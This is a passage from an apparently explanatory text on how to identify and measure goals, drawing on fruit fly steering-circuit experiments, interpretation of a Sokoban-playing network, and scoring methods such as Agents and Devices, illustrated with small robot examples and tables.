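Researchers who can examine a system's internal workings can look for a goal directly. They find a signal that might represent a goal, change it, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Two fruit fly studies published together in 2024 come close to an ideal example.

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held flies in place on an air-cushioned ball, surrounded by a screen that showed a bright vertical bar. As a fly turned on the ball, the bar moved around it as a distant landmark would. Flies in this set-up often keep to one apparently arbitrary direction for hundreds of body lengths.

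A fly's brain contains compass neurons, whose peak of activity shifts as the fly turns. Another group, FC2, also has a peak that shifts from side to side. While a fly walks straight, its heading and its goal direction are the same, so either peak could represent either direction. To tell which direction each peak represented, Mussells Pires and colleagues suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, as if the fly had been turned, and analysed the trials in which the fly then turned back. The compass peak moved by about 90 degrees, while the FC2 peak stayed where it was on average, as a goal signal should. However, choosing those trials meant assuming that the fly's goal had not changed.

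They then used a laser to activate FC2 neurons at one of two sites, separated by about half the width of the structure. If position in the structure represents direction, the flies should have switched between headings roughly 180 degrees apart. In 16 flies, the average difference between the two headings was 166 degrees. Ten control flies without the light-sensitive protein showed no such reliable shift.

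Activating FC2 neurons made flies settle on a particular heading. A signal that simply made them turn left would also change their heading, but it wouldn't make them settle on one. For comparison, Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated PFL3 neurons, which receive both the compass signal and the FC2 signal. Stimulating PFL3 neurons on one side generally made the fly turn to that side. PFL3 activity therefore works like a steering command, while FC2 activity sets the heading the fly steers toward.

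Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, explain how the comparison could work. We can draw the heading and the goal as arrows of length 1. The right-turning PFL3 cells receive the heading arrow rotated by 67.5 degrees one way, and the left-turning cells receive it rotated as far the other way. Each group adds the goal arrow to its rotated heading arrow, and the group with the longer sum sets the direction of the turn. A third group, PFL2, receives the heading arrow reversed and speeds up turns in either direction.

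| Fly is facing | Right-turning cells | Left-turning cells | PFL2 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal direction | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 30 degrees left of it | 1.89 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| The opposite direction | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2 |

In the second row, the right-turning cells outweigh the left-turning ones and the fly turns back towards its goal. In the last row, the two sides balance, so a fly with only PFL3 cells might get stuck facing the wrong way. PFL2 activity is highest there, and Westeinde and colleagues found that real flies turn quickly when they face away from their goal. They inferred each fly's goal from its behaviour and called the cells that supply the goal signal "putative". The direct evidence for that signal therefore comes from the FC2 experiments.

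Disabling part of the circuit also had the expected effect. Mussells Pires and colleagues blew air at flies from one direction, turned it off, and measured how well they kept to the remembered direction. Flies with some of their PFL3 cells silenced made larger errors than controls. The difference was borderline in the first run (p = 0.05) and clear in the second.

FC2 activity counts as a goal representation because changing it redirects the fly. It represents only a compass direction, not a place or a piece of food, and activating it doesn't explain why a fly normally chooses a particular direction. Mussells Pires and colleagues define the goal angle as the direction in which the fly "wishes" to walk, but their experiments identify that direction without showing that the fly has wishes.

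Later work examines other parts of the circuit. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes changing the fly's internal heading signal while recording from a steering neuron. *A framework for constructing insect steering circuits* describes a range of circuits that could all turn an insect towards its goal direction, so we can't infer a brain's wiring just from knowing that it compares heading with goal.

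### Reading a signal and changing it

Reading a signal is much easier than changing it. But Marom's robot showed that a program can read information from a system's activity even if the system never uses that information.

A program could also decode the wrong signal. While a fly walks straight, its heading and goal coincide, so the program could read the goal direction from the compass neurons, which track heading. Moving the bar reveals the error by separating heading from goal. Even then, the FC2 signal might be a by-product of another signal that does the steering. Only activating the FC2 neurons shows that their activity affects where the fly goes.

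Interventions can also mislead, because a strong stimulus may produce activity that never occurs naturally or disturb behaviour in some general way. Mussells Pires and colleagues reduced this risk by predicting the size of the shift in advance. Few of the many disturbances that could make a fly change direction would make it alternate between headings 166 degrees apart.

Researchers can carry out the same steps on an artificial network. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a deep network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network learned by standard deep reinforcement learning, not by local rules. The researchers found activity that corresponded to planned moves, watched the plans form, and changed the network's behavior by altering them. The network also performed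 better when it had extra computing time before it acted.

Researchers call the Sokoban network's training "model-free" because the learning method has no model of the game to plan with. Akam and colleagues use the same word for strategies that psychologists regard as habits, but the Sokoban network learned to plan through model-free training.

### Scoring goal-directedness

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, try to measure how goal-directed a system is by comparing two kinds of explanation for its behaviour. The system is described either as a "device", which maps inputs to outputs, or as an "agent", in terms of what it optimises. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each explanation is, and illustrate the method with an object moving around a simple grid.

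A much smaller example shows how the answer depends on the list of possible goals. Suppose a robot meets obstacles on its left or right and always turns away from them. We start with even odds that it is an "agent" or a "device". A device could turn left or right in each of the two situations, so there are four possible devices, and only one always turns away. If all four are equally likely, the probability of the observed behaviour is ¼ for a device. If avoiding contact is the only goal we consider, that probability is 1 for an agent, so the chance that the robot is an agent rises to 80 percent.

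Suppose we also consider three other goals: making contact, always turning left and always turning right. If all four goals are equally likely, the agent explanation also gives the behaviour a probability of ¼, and the chance that the robot is an agent goes back to 50 percent. The robot is the same, but we have now allowed a goal for every possible device, much as the triviality argument does.

The comparison becomes more useful with more situations. With ten situations and two choices in each, there are 1,024 possible devices. If we still allow only four goals and one of them predicts all ten choices, the odds are 256 to 1 in favour of "agent". This fits Dennett's view that a goal description is worth having when it is short and predicts a lot.

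*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different measure. It starts with a chosen goal, written as a utility function that gives each result a number. For every average utility the system could achieve, they find the most random behaviour that achieves it. They then pick the one that best predicts what the system does. The score is how much better that prediction is than guessing.

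Suppose the robot turns away 90 percent of the time. For the goal of avoiding contact, the best-fitting behaviour turns away 90 percent of the time and is otherwise random. In bits, the score is

1 + 0.9 × log₂(0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1) = 0.53

A robot that always turned away would score 1, and one that turned at random would score 0. Suppose half the obstacles are curtains too soft to close a touch switch, and the robot turns away from curtains and walls equally often, even though its sensors can tell them apart.

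| Goal considered | Walls only | Half walls, half curtains |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the switches open | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Turn away from anything the range finders detect | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Close the switches | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Always turn left | 0 | 0 |

The first two goals get the same score with walls only, but different scores when there are also curtains. If the robot's sensors couldn't distinguish curtains from walls, both goals would still score 0.53.

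The third row follows from the definition, although it looks absurd. The measure covers every average utility the robot could achieve, including low ones, so consistently failing at a goal is as predictable as consistently succeeding. Anyone who uses the score therefore has to check separately whether the system does better or worse than chance at the goal.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises both MacDermott's definition and attempts to find goals inside a network, and concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. The examples support part of this conclusion, since nobody can calculate a score until they choose which goals to consider. But two researchers who agree on the goals and situations will calculate the same score, and new situations such as the curtains can show that one goal predicts behaviour better than another. The objection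 to looking inside a network is more convincing when researchers are searching for an unspecified goal than when they have a particular signal and a prediction about what changing it will do, as in the fly.

### The tests applied to four systems

In the table below, "tested" means the result comes from an experiment or simulation, and "predicted" means it follows from the wiring and the learning rule. "Unknown" means the mechanism is too poorly understood to support a prediction, which is the case only for the neuron culture. The map-building network is the Graz model, including the shallow version that steered a simulated robot.

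| Test | Collision robot | Neuron culture | Crawling humanoid | Map-building network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devalue the outcome | **Predicted:** keeps turning away with its switches disconnected | **Unknown** | **Predicted:** no effect, since it stores no outcome | **Predicted:** keeps heading for the target until someone changes the input |
| Break the link between action and outcome | **Predicted:** turns more sharply if bumps follow every warning | **Tested:** no lasting improvement when pulses stopped at random | **Predicted:** no effect, since no outcome guides its learning | **Predicted:** relearns what its actions do from prediction errors |
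| Block the usual route or method | **Predicted:** no other method without new learning | **Unknown** | **Predicted:** falls into another movement pattern | **Tested:** avoided most obstacles added after training, but sometimes got stuck among many |
| Move the target | **Predicted:** no effect, since it has no stored target | **Unknown** | **Predicted:** no effect, for the same reason | **Tested:** takes a new route without new learning |
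| Change a candidate goal signal | **Predicted:** no such signal to change | **Unknown** | **Predicted:** no such signal to change | **Tested:** changing the target input redirects it |
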